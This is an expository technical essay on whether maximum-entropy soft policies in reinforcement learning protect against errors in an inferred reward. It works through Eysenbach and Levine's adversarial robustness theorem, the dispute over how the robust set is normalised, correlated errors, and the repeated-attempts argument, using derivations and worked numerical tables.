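# Maximum-entropy policies as protection against errors in an inferred reward

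## Soft policies and errors in an inferred reward

A maximum-entropy policy, or soft policy, is a rule for choosing actions at random, with more probability on the actions that look better and at least a little on all the others. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect a numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes only the expected reward, to which the soft version adds a bonus for spreading probability over several actions.

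One argument for the entropy bonus is that it protects against errors in the reward. People often cannot write down exactly what they want, so the agent works from an estimate. If it always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, it may pick the one the estimate overrates most. Some researchers have proved theorems to the effect that a soft policy guards against this. Others reply that a soft policy protects against only some errors, and that the protection weakens when the estimate overrates several actions together.

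A *state* s is the agent's situation, and an *action* a is something it can do there. Each action earns a numerical *reward* r(s, a) and leads to a next state, which may be random. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, defines the ordinary problem as finding the policy with the largest expected total reward. If the agent can see the whole state, at least one optimal policy never randomises, as Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* An agent that treats its reward as correct can therefore follow a *hard policy*, which always takes the action with the highest value.

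Eysenbach and Levine examine three common reasons for using a randomised policy and find a problem with each. Soft policies explore well during training, but many papers then evaluate a deterministic version of the trained policy. Soft policies also follow from an analogy with probabilistic inference, but taken literally, the analogy implies that the agent should seek risk. Finally, the entropy bonus may smooth the optimisation, but this doesn't explain why solving a smoother, different problem should solve the original one. They propose instead that soft policies are the right answer when the reward is uncertain or variable.

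### The one-state case

Take a single state and a finite list of actions, so that a policy is just a list of probabilities π(a). *Entropy* measures how evenly the list is spread:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The sum runs over the actions and the logarithm is the natural one. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log n, when n actions share the probability equally (0.69 for two actions). The soft agent maximises

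Σ π(a) r(a) + α H(π)

where the *temperature* α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth.

Solving this takes one more definition. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of a policy π from another policy q is KL(π‖q) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/q(a)]. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. Now consider the candidate

π_α(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(r(b)/α) summed over all actions b.

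Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = α log π_α(a) + α log Z. Put that into the objective in place of r(a), collect terms, and the objective becomes

α log Z − α KL(π‖π_α)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π = π_α and negative for every other policy. So π_α is the soft policy, and the maximum value of the objective is α log Z. The exponential form of π_α is the Boltzmann distribution from physics. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) uses the same argument.

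The odds between two actions are exp((r(a) − r(b))/α), so only differences in reward relative to α matter. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the policy unchanged. So does doubling all the rewards and the temperature together, so a temperature is high or low only relative to the scale of the rewards. As α goes to 0, the odds in favour of a strictly better action grow without limit and the soft policy becomes the hard one, with actions that tie exactly for best sharing the probability equally. As α goes to infinity, all the odds go to 1 and the policy becomes uniform. Between these limits, every action keeps some probability, though it can be very small. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns learners against reading the bonus as a preference for randomness, since the reward can dominate wherever one action is clearly better.

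A two-action example from Eysenbach and Levine makes this concrete. The inferred rewards are 2 and 1, and α = 1. Then exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, which sum to 10.11, so the soft policy takes the first action with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. Other temperatures give other splits:

| α | Probability of the first action | Expected inferred reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
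| 0 (hard policy) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 0.69 |

At α = 1 the soft policy scores 1.73 + 0.58 = 2.31 on the combined objective, which is log 10.11, as the derivation requires. The hard policy scores 2 and an even split scores 2.19. In plain inferred reward, though, the soft policy is 0.27 worse than the hard one. If the inferred rewards are right, that is a pure loss. (The two authors go on to let an adversary alter the two rewards, which is how they illustrate their robustness theorem.)

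Plain entropy treats the uniform policy as the neutral starting point, but another policy is often better, such as the behaviour of a trusted person or of an earlier system. A penalty for departing from this *reference policy* π₀, −α KL(π‖π₀), can replace the bonus αH(π). The same derivation then gives probabilities proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α). With a uniform reference, the penalty equals the entropy bonus up to a constant, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) note in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, so plain entropy is a special case. The choice of reference can matter a great deal. If the reference takes the first action only one time in ten, the probability of that action in the example drops from 0.73 to 0.23.

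### Many steps

Over many steps the agent adds up both the rewards and the entropies along its path. Write Q(s, a) for the soft value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) for the soft value of being in s at all. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] and V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over where chance may lead, and the discount γ shrinks later rewards. The soft policy keeps its one-state form with Q in place of r: π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). Because future entropy counts, the agent also places a value on having options. If every action everywhere earns zero, a final state with ten actions is worth α log 10, about 2.3α, more than a final state with one. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports agents that keep away from states with few available actions, at some cost in reward, with the temperature governing how far away they keep. One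 detail in the formula is easy to get wrong. The average over next states has to be a plain average, and Levine shows that the most direct derivation from probability theory puts a second soft maximum there instead. The resulting agent behaves as if it could steer chance, and takes extreme risks for a small probability of a high reward. Holding the transition probabilities fixed removes the fault.

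### The inferred reward and its error

A learner usually infers a reward from comparisons or demonstrations. With comparisons, people say which of two outcomes they prefer, and the learner fits rewards under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). With demonstrations, a common method assumes that the demonstrator follows a soft policy and looks for the rewards that best explain the demonstrator's choices. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the two models have the same mathematical form.

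Soft policies therefore have two largely unrelated uses, as a model of the person and as the agent's own policy. Modelling a person as noisy is a way to interpret their choices, but it is not a reason to make the agent noisy too.

From here on, r is the *inferred reward*. The *true reward* is the one that in fact measures how well the agent does, and nobody observes it directly. The *reward error* is the difference:

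Δ(s, a) = inferred reward − true reward

A positive Δ means that the inferred reward overrates the action. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that comparisons determine only differences between rewards. The size of Δ for a single action therefore means little until someone fixes a zero point.

How large Δ can get depends on what the learner can assume about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) bounds the largest error for an exactly Boltzmann demonstrator in terms of how often the demonstrator visited each state. If the learner knows only that the demonstrator has low regret over time, it can recover the preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing else about the preferences. This is a particular concern for soft policies, which use the whole ranking of actions and the gaps within it, while a hard policy needs only the top action.

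### What "robust" can mean

Researchers attach at least four meanings to the claim that a policy is robust to reward errors:

- It has a high *worst-case reward*. Eysenbach and Levine define robustness this way: fix a set of possible true rewards, and choose the policy whose lowest expected reward over that set is as high as possible.
- It has a high *expected true reward*, averaging over the possible true rewards according to how likely each one is.
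- It has low *regret*, the gap between what the agent gets and what the best policy for the true reward would have got.
- It has low *variance*, so that results differ little from one possible true reward to another.

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) distinguish worst-case robustness from good average performance. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) report worst-case reward, average reward and variance separately.

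The best policy can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose that in the two-action example there is an 80% chance that the inferred rewards of 2 and 1 are right, and a 20% chance that the first action actually has a reward of −2.

| Policy | True reward if the inference is right | True reward if it is wrong | Expected true reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action (hard) | 2 | −2 | 1.20 | 3 |
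| First action 73% of the time (soft, α = 1) | 1.73 | −1.19 | 1.15 | 2.19 |
| First action 25% of the time | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Always the second action | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The hard policy has the highest expected reward. Always taking the second action has the best worst case and no variance between the two possibilities. A 25% mixture has the smallest maximum regret. The soft policy at α = 1 is not the best on any of these measures, though the numbers are invented and it would do better with others. It has a better worst case than the hard policy but a lower average reward, and people who disagree about soft policies are sometimes just using different measures.

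The term "variance" is also ambiguous, because spreading probability across actions can make a policy's expected reward vary less across the possible true rewards, but choosing the action at random adds another kind of variation. If two actions are known to have rewards of 2 and 1, the hard policy always gets 2, while the soft policy sometimes gets 1.

"Robust" can also mean robust to changes in the world while the reward stays the same. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the experimenters then put an obstacle in the way. The hard policy had learned one route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the soft policy had learned many and often got around it. This is good evidence that variety helps when a route is blocked, but much weaker evidence that it helps when the reward is wrong, because the goal in that experiment was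 correct throughout.

### What "correlated" can mean

Errors can be correlated across actions. If the reward were inferred many times, each time from new data, the errors Δ(a) and Δ(b) would vary, and they are correlated if they tend to rise and fall together. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers will tend to overrate all the long answers available in a given state. If every action in a state has the same error, the differences in reward stay the same, and so do the hard and soft policies. A shared error can distort the choice when only some of the actions have it.

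Errors can also be correlated across states, and then even an error that is the same for every action in a state does damage. If the inferred reward overrates every action in state s by c, the policy within s does not change. But V(s) rises by c, or by more if the agent can return to s, so every action that leads to s looks better than it is. The damage then depends on the policy's *occupancy*, which is how often it visits each state, or each state and action, over time. A policy can spread its probability widely across the actions in each state and still spend most of its time in a region that the inferred reward overrates.

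The third usage refers to the correlation between the inferred reward and the true one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call an inferred or hand-written reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Their traffic example uses average vehicle speed as a stand-in for short commutes, which works under ordinary human driving. The definition doesn't limit errors in states and actions the base policy never visits. This kind of correlation is desirable, and it is compatible with any amount of the other two kinds. For example, if the inferred reward overrates everything by 5, the errors are perfectly shared and the inferred and true rewards still have a correlation of 1. From here on, the main subject is errors shared across actions and across states, called *shared errors*.

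A little arithmetic shows where the disagreement about soft policies comes from. In one state, the expected true reward of any policy is

Σ π(a) r(a) − Σ π(a) Δ(a)

so the policy falls short of what it appears to earn by the average error of the actions it takes. The hard policy suffers the full error of its one favourite. The soft policy suffers a weighted average, and pays for the privilege in inferred reward. In the two-action example it comes out ahead only if the first action's error exceeds the second's by more than 1, which is to say only if the inference has ranked the two actions the wrong way round. If the first action is overrated by 1.5 and the second not at all, the soft policy truly earns 0.63 and the hard one 0.50. If both are overrated by 1.5, the soft policy earns 0.23 and the hard one still earns 0.50. Nobody disputes these sums. The dispute is over which of the two cases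 is closer to the errors that inferred rewards really have, and over whether to judge by the worst case or the average. Against which errors does spreading probability help, and by how much?

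## The view that a soft policy is the best reply to an adversarial change of reward

Suppose an imagined adversary picks the true reward after seeing the agent's policy, and a particular formula limits how far the true reward can depart from the inferred one. Then the soft policy has the highest worst-case reward of any policy. This can be useful even if no real adversary exists because, as Eysenbach and Levine argue in their 2019 paper, a policy's score against the adversary is the lowest it can get under any reward the adversary could have picked.

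Randomising helps because the adversary knows the policy's probabilities but has to choose before the agent draws its action. The two authors compare this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who knows it, while a player who picks all three moves with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone.

### From forecasts to rewards

Eysenbach and Levine trace the idea to a result about forecasting that Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid published in 2004. A forecaster announces a probability q(x) for each possible outcome and incurs a *log-loss* of −log q(x) for the outcome x that occurs. The forecast with the highest entropy has the smallest worst-case expected loss. With two outcomes and no other information, an even forecast has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, whichever outcome occurs. A forecast of 73% and 27% has a loss of only 0.31 if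 the likelier outcome occurs, but 1.31 if the other one does. Brian Ziebart and colleagues extended the result to conditional probabilities, which make up a policy.

The 2019 paper applies the result about forecasts to rewards. The adversary can choose any probabilities q(a) over the agent's actions, and the true reward is r(a) − log q(a). In effect, the adversary forecasts the agent's action, and the agent earns a bonus for actions that were given a low probability. The adversary minimises the expected bonus by forecasting correctly, with q = π, and the expected bonus is then the entropy of the policy. So the agent's worst-case expected reward is its expected inferred reward plus the entropy of its policy, which is what a soft agent maximises at α = 1.

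According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee described the same game in 2014 for a single decision, with an adversary who incurs a penalty for altering the payoffs. In 2021 Hisham Husain, Kamil Ciosek and Ryota Tomioka extended it to a broad class of penalties on the policy. That year Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor worked in the opposite direction, from a chosen set of rewards to the penalty that protects against it. Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper gave a set of rewards that the entropy bonus protects against over many steps.

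### The theorem in one state

Take one state with A actions. The agent commits to a policy π. The adversary then picks an error Δ(a) for each action, so that the true reward is r(a) − Δ(a), subject to a budget ε:

α log[(1/A) Σ exp(Δ(a)/α)] ≤ ε

The left side is a kind of average of the errors. If every action has the same error c, the left side equals c. If the errors differ, it lies between their plain average and the largest error, and is closer to the largest when α is small.

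The theorem is that the lowest expected true reward the adversary can force on a policy π is

E[r] + α(H(π) − log A) − ε

where E[r] is the expected inferred reward. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, state the result with both a temperature and a budget, and note that earlier versions left out one or the other.

The proof takes a few lines. The agent's expected true reward is E[r] − Σ π(a) Δ(a), so the adversary wants to make Σ π(a) Δ(a) as large as the budget allows. Define

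q(a) = exp(Δ(a)/α) / Σ exp(Δ(b)/α)

These numbers are positive and add up to 1, so q is itself a policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Δ(a) = α log q(a) + α log Σ exp(Δ(b)/α)

Now average both sides over the agent's policy. The last term doesn't depend on a, and the budget says that it is at most ε + α log A. The average of log q(a) is −H(π) − KL(π‖q), by the definitions of entropy and KL divergence. Therefore

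Σ π(a) Δ(a) ≤ ε + α log A − αH(π) − α KL(π‖q)

The KL divergence is never negative. The adversary does best by making it zero, with q = π, and by spending the whole budget. Subtracting the result from E[r] gives the theorem. Putting q = π back into the formula for Δ(a) also gives the worst error itself:

Δ(a) = α log(A π(a)) + ε

At ε = 0, then, the adversary makes an action worse than it looks if the agent takes it more often than 1 time in A, and better than it looks if the agent takes it less often. (If the policy never takes some action, the adversary lets the true reward of that action grow without limit. The worst case is then a limit that the adversary can approach but never quite reach.)

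The terms α log A and ε are the same for every policy, so the policy with the best worst case is the soft policy π_α, which maximises E[r] + αH(π). Its guaranteed reward is α log(Z/A) − ε, where Z is the sum of exp(r(a)/α) from the definition of the soft policy. Rewriting the soft objective as in the one-state case earlier shows that any other policy π has a guarantee lower by α KL(π‖π_α).

The worst error against the soft policy makes all the actions equally good. Since α log π_α(a) = r(a) − α log Z, the true reward r(a) − Δ(a) equals α log(Z/A) − ε for every action. Every policy would earn the same under that reward, so no policy can have a higher guarantee than the soft policy. The adversary can't reduce the soft policy's reward any further, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone, and the soft policy and this error form a Nash equilibrium. Brekelmans and colleagues credit this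 indifference condition in the one-step case to Ortega and Lee, and also show that it fails for policies that aren't optimal.

### The two-action example

If the inferred rewards are again 2 and 1, with α = 1 and ε = 0, the soft policy takes the first action with probability 0.73. The worst errors are then log(2 × 0.73) = 0.38 and log(2 × 0.27) = −0.62. The adversary subtracts these errors, which changes the rewards from (2, 1) to (1.62, 1.62), so the soft policy earns 1.62.

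Against the hard policy, the adversary can lower the first action's reward by as much as log 2 (about 0.69), provided that it raises the second action's reward enormously. The hard policy never takes the second action, so it gets only 2 − 0.69 = 1.31. An even split is guaranteed 1.50, and a policy that always takes the second action is guaranteed 0.31.

The gap between the soft and hard policies depends on the temperature:

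| α | Largest overrating the budget allows at ε = 0 | Guarantee of the soft policy | Guarantee of the hard policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 3.47 | 1.52 | −1.47 |

The soft policy's advantage is less than 0.01 at α = 0.25 and almost 3 at α = 5. Most of that difference comes from the adversary, because α appears in its budget as well as in the policy. As α rises, the adversary gets stronger, and the hard policy's guarantee falls sharply while the soft policy's falls slowly towards 1.50, the average of the two inferred rewards. If the adversary's α stays at 1, the agent gains nothing by raising its own temperature above 1. Its guarantee is 1.62 at a temperature of 1, 1.54 at 5 and 1.38 at 0.25.

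Anyone using the theorem has to know how large the errors in the reward can be and set the temperature α to match, because the theorem doesn't specify one.

### What the budget allows

The exponential limits overrating more tightly than underrating. At α = 1 and ε = 0, with two actions, the two exponentials can add up to at most 2. If the inferred reward overrates the first action by 0.5, the first exponential is 1.65, so the inferred reward must underrate the second action by at least 1.05 to keep the sum within 2. Underrating an action can offset only a limited amount of overrating, because it lowers that action's exponential from 1 towards 0 and no further.

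An inferred reward that overrates one action and gets everything else right is therefore never in the zero-budget set. A positive ε lets it in. In the earlier case where the inferred reward overrates only the first action, by 1.5, the budget has to be at least 1.01, which brings the soft policy's guarantee down from 1.62 to 0.61 and the hard policy's from 1.31 to 0.30. Since the two policies truly earn 0.63 and 0.50 there, the guarantee is nearly exact for the soft policy and too gloomy about the hard one. (Overrating both actions by 1.5 takes a budget of 1.5.)

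No single action can be overrated by more than α log A + ε. With α = 1, the first term is 0.69 for two actions and 6.9 for a thousand, so the limit depends on how one counts actions. Splitting one action into ten near-identical versions leaves the agent's real options unchanged, but it changes A, and with it the uniform policy and the set of errors the guarantee covers.

A reference policy π₀ other than the uniform one makes this choice explicit. Brekelmans and colleagues give the zero-budget constraint as

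Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

The worst error is then α log(π(a)/π₀(a)), and the inferred reward can overrate an action by at most α log(1/π₀(a)). If there are two actions and the reference takes the first one time in ten, then at α = 1 the inferred reward can overrate the first by up to 2.30 and the second by only 0.11. This seems sensible when the reference is something like past human behaviour, because the inferred reward is likely to be less accurate for actions that people rarely took. Using a uniform reference amounts to assuming that the inferred reward is equally unreliable for every action.

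### The dispute over normalisation

Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 version of the budget leaves out the factor 1/A:

α log Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ ε

This seemingly minor detail led to opposite conclusions. At ε = 0 the exponentials can add up to at most 1, so none can exceed 1 and no Δ(a) can be positive. Every reward in the set is therefore at least as high as the inferred reward for every action. The inferred reward isn't in the set, because with no errors the exponentials add up to A.

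The guarantee fails on the inferred reward. In the two-action example, this version guarantees the soft policy 2.31, the full value of the entropy objective, but the policy earns 1.73 on the inferred rewards. Eysenbach and Levine write in the introduction to their 2021 paper that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is "*not* robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". The passage is about changes in how the world behaves, for which they recommend training on a deliberately pessimistic reward, but the statement applies equally to the zero-budget reward set.

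An appendix to the same paper also reports that a higher temperature makes the robust set smaller, which the authors call somewhat surprising. Suppose the true reward of both actions is 1 higher than the inferred one. At α = 1 the exponentials add up to 0.74, which is within the limit of 1, but at α = 2 they add up to 1.21, which exceeds it. The authors add that a larger robust set isn't always desirable, since an agent that has to be robust to everything may have to do nothing. Their results on changed dynamics in the main text suggest the opposite effect, with higher temperatures making the set larger.

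Brekelmans and colleagues object to both conclusions. They argue for analysing the entropy bonus as a KL divergence from a reference policy whose probabilities add up to 1, which restores the factor 1/A. The zero-budget set then contains the inferred reward and rewards that are lower for some actions and higher for others. It also grows with the temperature. For example, suppose the inferred reward overrates the first action by 0.5 and underrates the second by 1. At α = 1 the average exponential is 1.01, so the true reward is just outside the set. At α = 2 the average falls to 0.95, so the true reward is inside it.

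The two sets differ only by a shift of α log A. Setting ε = α log A in the 2021 budget turns it into the zero-budget version that Brekelmans and colleagues prefer. The 2021 theorem allows a positive ε but also equates the worst-case reward with the entropy objective. These claims are inconsistent because the proof above, with the 1/A left out, gives a worst case of E[r] + αH(π) − ε, which equals the entropy objective only when ε = 0. The slip doesn't change which policy is best, since ε is the same for all policies.

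Brekelmans and colleagues have the stronger argument for inferred rewards. A set that covers only underrated actions is no use to someone who worries that the inferred reward overrates an action. Their version offers a lower guarantee, 1.62 instead of 2.31, but over a set that includes overrated actions. Neither side has found an error in the other's policy, and in one state the two versions recommend the same behaviour.

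Over many steps, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty from a uniform reference can lead to different behaviour if the number of actions, A, varies from state to state. With the entropy bonus, the agent values having more actions available. The KL penalty removes that value because it subtracts α log A in each state. The two also differ when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, because the total subtracted then depends on the number of steps.

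Ashlag and colleagues' summary table omits the constant α log A from the worst-case reward for policy entropy. It lists r − α log π − ε, which should be r − α log π − α log A − ε. The table correctly subtracts α log A in the guaranteed reward, so the average of the listed worst-case reward under the policy exceeds the guarantee by α log A. In the two-action example, the listed expression gives 2.31 for each action, but the adversary can force the reward down to 1.62. The table's other two rows have matching omissions.

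### Many steps

When there are many states, one budget covers all of them. In the version that Ashlag and colleagues give for policy entropy, the amount of budget the adversary uses in each state is still α log of the average of exp(Δ/α), and the average of this amount over the states that the policy visits must stay within ε. The one-state proof applies in every state, so the worst-case reward becomes the expected inferred reward plus α times the average of H − log A, minus ε. The equality therefore still holds, and the soft policy still has the best guarantee.

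Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst error for the optimal soft policy with a KL penalty is Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which the value of an action exceeds the soft value of the state. This amount is called the action's *advantage*. The adversary lowers the reward of each action with a positive advantage and raises the reward of the others until the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

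They illustrate this in a small grid world where the agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square just to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises it for moving up or down, towards the water. These changes shrink as the temperature falls, and at the lowest temperature the agent behaves almost like a hard one. The colours in their picture come from the formula for the worst error, so the picture shows what the theorem implies about this grid and doesn't test the agent against errors from other sources.

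With only one state, the budget doesn't depend on the policy, so all policies face the same set of possible true rewards. This no longer holds over many steps because, as Eysenbach and Levine note, the adversary can see which states the policy visits before choosing where to make its changes. Changes in a state that the policy never visits use up none of the budget, so the adversary can change the reward there by any amount. Two policies that visit different states therefore face different sets of possible true rewards, and comparing their guarantees doesn't hold fixed what people might really want.

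One way to avoid this problem is to give each state its own budget. The set of allowed reward changes is then the same for all policies, and the soft policy still has the best worst case if the number of steps is fixed and every state has the same number of actions. But this assumes that the limit on errors in one state doesn't depend on the errors in any other.

### Several robust sets for one bonus

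A bigger limitation is that the exponential budget defining the robust set was derived from the penalty rather than from measurements of how learned rewards go wrong. By their own description, Brekelmans and colleagues start with the entropy bonus or a KL penalty and derive the set of errors against which that penalty is the best defence.

The entropy bonus doesn't correspond to a single set of errors. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Derman and her co-authors associate the same KL penalty with a smaller set, which gives each action its own floor. The errors must satisfy Δ(a) ≤ α log(π(a)/π₀(a)) for each action, with no trade-off between actions. The worst case is the same, so the objective and the best policy are the same, but this set depends on the policy even in a single state. Eysenbach and Levine point out that other measures of entropy would give other sets. We can therefore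 infer very little from an agent's use of the entropy bonus about which errors its designers had in mind.

A worked example in the 2021 paper shows how odd the exponential set can be. The action is a number between −10 and 10, and the inferred reward includes a penalty equal to the squared distance from a target. In the true reward, the target is elsewhere and the penalty is half as large. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that the soft policy is robust to shifts in the target up to a size that grows with the square root of the budget. (Their condition contains an extra log 20 that the integral doesn't produce, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) With a normalised budget of zero, α = 1 and the original target at the midpoint, the condition allows the target to move by up to 1.44.

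This apparent protection against a misunderstood goal depends on halving the penalty. That makes distant actions much better than the inferred reward suggested, which frees up budget for the shift. If the penalty stays at full strength, moving the target by just 1 takes a budget of 17.3, because the inferred reward now badly overrates actions at the far end of the range. Those actions count towards the budget even though the agent would almost never take them.

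The soft policy also does no better than the hard one in this example. If the penalty is the only part of the reward that depends on the action, the soft policy centres on the same action as the hard policy and adds noise with a variance of one half. The noise lowers the expected reward by 0.25 at the halved penalty and by 0.5 at the full one, however far the target has moved. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the lowest reward over the whole set. The soft policy has the better worst case because the set also contains rewards that sharply penalize the one action the hard policy takes. The hard policy can still earn more on a particular true reward inside the set.

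It would make more sense to start with a set of rewards that someone thinks are possible and work out the best policy from there. Eysenbach and Levine consider this approach in an appendix, where they first prove that every such problem has a solution that is a soft policy for some reward. The result is weaker than it sounds, because any policy that gives every action some probability is the soft policy for the reward log π(a). As they acknowledge, one needs to know the solution already to write down that reward.

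Their more useful, practical method is to search for a pessimistic reward r* such that Σ exp(r*(a) − r′(a)) is at most 1 for every possible true reward r′, and then follow the soft policy for r*. They tested it on ten one-state problems, each with five actions and five randomly drawn possible reward functions. It reached 91% of the best achievable worst-case reward. A policy based on the lowest possible reward for each action reached 56%, and choosing uniformly at random reached 60%.

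This is good evidence that soft policies can be useful tools for robustness, but not evidence for running one on the inferred reward. When the first action's true reward might be −2 instead of 2, as in the earlier table of policies, the pessimistic method correctly settles on always taking the second action. A soft policy on the inferred rewards takes the second action less than half the time at any finite temperature, because it always favors the action with the higher inferred reward.

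### Experiments with an adversarial reward

Eysenbach and Levine tested the reward theorem experimentally in both papers. In 2019 they used ten one-state problems, each with five actions, where the agent learned the rewards from noisy samples. They compared the soft policy with *fictitious play*, a standard method for two-player games in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's past choices. They scored both methods on the worst reward in the set r − log q. The soft policy converged to the best possible score, but fictitious play did so only when it could see the rewards of actions it hadn't taken.

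For the 2021 test, Eysenbach and Levine used four simulated control tasks with continuous actions from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems. They trained a soft agent with α = 1/5, a standard agent without the entropy bonus, and a version of fictitious play that used an adversarially chosen reward at each update, each with five random seeds. They report that both the soft and standard agents earned high ordinary reward, but only the soft agent did well on the worst-case reward.

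The worst-case reward in that test was r − log π(a|s). Its expected value is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, so the experimenters scored the agents on the same kind of objective that they had trained only the soft agent to maximise. Entropy had a weight of 1/5 in training and 1 in the score. With continuous actions, entropy falls towards minus infinity as a policy concentrates on a single action, so a standard agent that had learned the tasks perfectly could still get a terrible score.

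The experiment shows that the algorithm can maximise this objective in problems too large to solve exactly, and that ordinary training doesn't do so by accident. It doesn't show that the soft agent copes better with a mistaken reward, because the only mistakes in the rewards were the ones the theorem prescribes. Testing that would require errors from another source. For example, the experimenters could fit a reward to people's comparisons or demonstrations, train soft and hard agents on it, and score both on a true reward that neither had seen.

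## The view that a soft policy suits an agent unsure which goal is meant

A hard policy can fail even without an adversary. If an agent doesn't know which outcome people want and always acts on its best guess, it will repeat that guess however often it turns out wrong. Eysenbach and Levine make this argument for soft policies in their 2019 paper, as well as the one about an adversary. In their simplest example, a cookie is in one of two jars. An agent that always looks in the left jar will never find a cookie in the right one. They also describe a physician who prescribes one medicine after another until the patient recovers.

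### Trying until something works

In the formal version, one action from a finite list is the target. The agent has a belief p(a), the probability that action a is the target. Chance draws the target from p once, and the target then stays fixed. The agent keeps drawing actions from the same policy π until it hits the target. (The authors call this a *meta-POMDP*, and in general their target can be a whole sequence of actions.)

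If the target is a, each attempt succeeds with probability π(a), so the agent needs 1/π(a) attempts on average. Averaging over the belief gives the expected number of attempts:

Σ p(a)/π(a)

Adding a little probability to action a lowers this sum at the rate p(a)/π(a)². At the best policy the rate is the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could do better by moving probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate. So π(a)² is proportional to p(a), which means that

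π(a) = √p(a) / Σ √p(b)

and the expected number of attempts is (Σ √p(a))². If the agent is 90% sure that the first of two actions is the target, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Probabilities | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 and 0 | infinite |
| Matching the belief | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2 |
| Even split | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| Square root of the belief | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.6 |

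Always choosing the first action takes an infinite number of tries on average, because there is a one in ten chance that it never succeeds. Choosing each action with the probability the agent assigns to it is no better than choosing uniformly at random, because each term p(a)/π(a) is then 1 and the sum is the number of actions, whatever the agent believes.

The square-root policy is a soft policy with α = 1 and inferred reward r(a) = ½ log p(a), because then exp(r(a)) = √p(a). Conversely, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a soft policy at α = 1 is the best reply to a belief proportional to exp(2r(a)). For the inferred rewards of 2 and 1 used earlier, this belief is 88% for the first action and 12% for the second.

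This view changes what the reward means. The difference between two actions' rewards now measures how much more likely one is to be the target, and every action except the target is equally useless. An ordinary inferred reward measures how good each action is, so an agent can be certain that one action is worth 2 and another 1. It then has no uncertainty for a soft policy to handle.

Eysenbach and Levine argue that soft policies may work well in practice because each one minimises the expected number of attempts for *some* belief, even if nobody knows which. This is true but is weak support for soft policies, because even a bad policy is optimal for a belief proportional to π(a)² if it gives every action some probability.

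They also ran a simulation with the same set-up as their 2019 test against an adversary, but with ½ log p(a) as the reward. The soft policy converged to the smallest possible number of attempts. They had already put the square root into the reward, so this result checks the algebra but does not show whether a reward inferred from people would have the right form.

### An agent that remembers its failures

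One objection is that a sensible agent would try the other action if the likelier one failed, rather than keep drawing from the same policy. In the example, that strategy takes one attempt with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1, an average of 1.1, compared with 1.6 for the best soft policy.

Ghosh, Levine and colleagues prove the general version. An agent with memory does best by trying the options from most to least likely, without randomness. The square-root policy is best only among memoryless policies, which cannot depend on what has already failed.

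In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine concede that this assumption is strong, but defend it as realistic where failing at one task gives no information about the true task. This defense does not seem to fit the problem they set, where the target stays fixed and a failure always rules out the action just tried. The assumption would better suit a system that restarts after each attempt with no record of the previous ones.

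The result also holds only if the target stays the same across attempts. If the target were redrawn at random before each attempt, always choosing the first action would succeed 90% of the time and take 1.11 attempts on average, while the square-root policy would succeed 70% of the time and take 1.43.

The agent also needs plenty of attempts. With only one, the hard policy again succeeds 90% of the time and the square-root policy 70%. Suppose instead that each failure leaves a probability γ of getting another attempt. For the 90% belief, the formula in Ghosh and colleagues' appendix implies that the hard policy remains the best memoryless policy until γ exceeds two thirds. As γ approaches 1, the best memoryless policy approaches the square-root policy.

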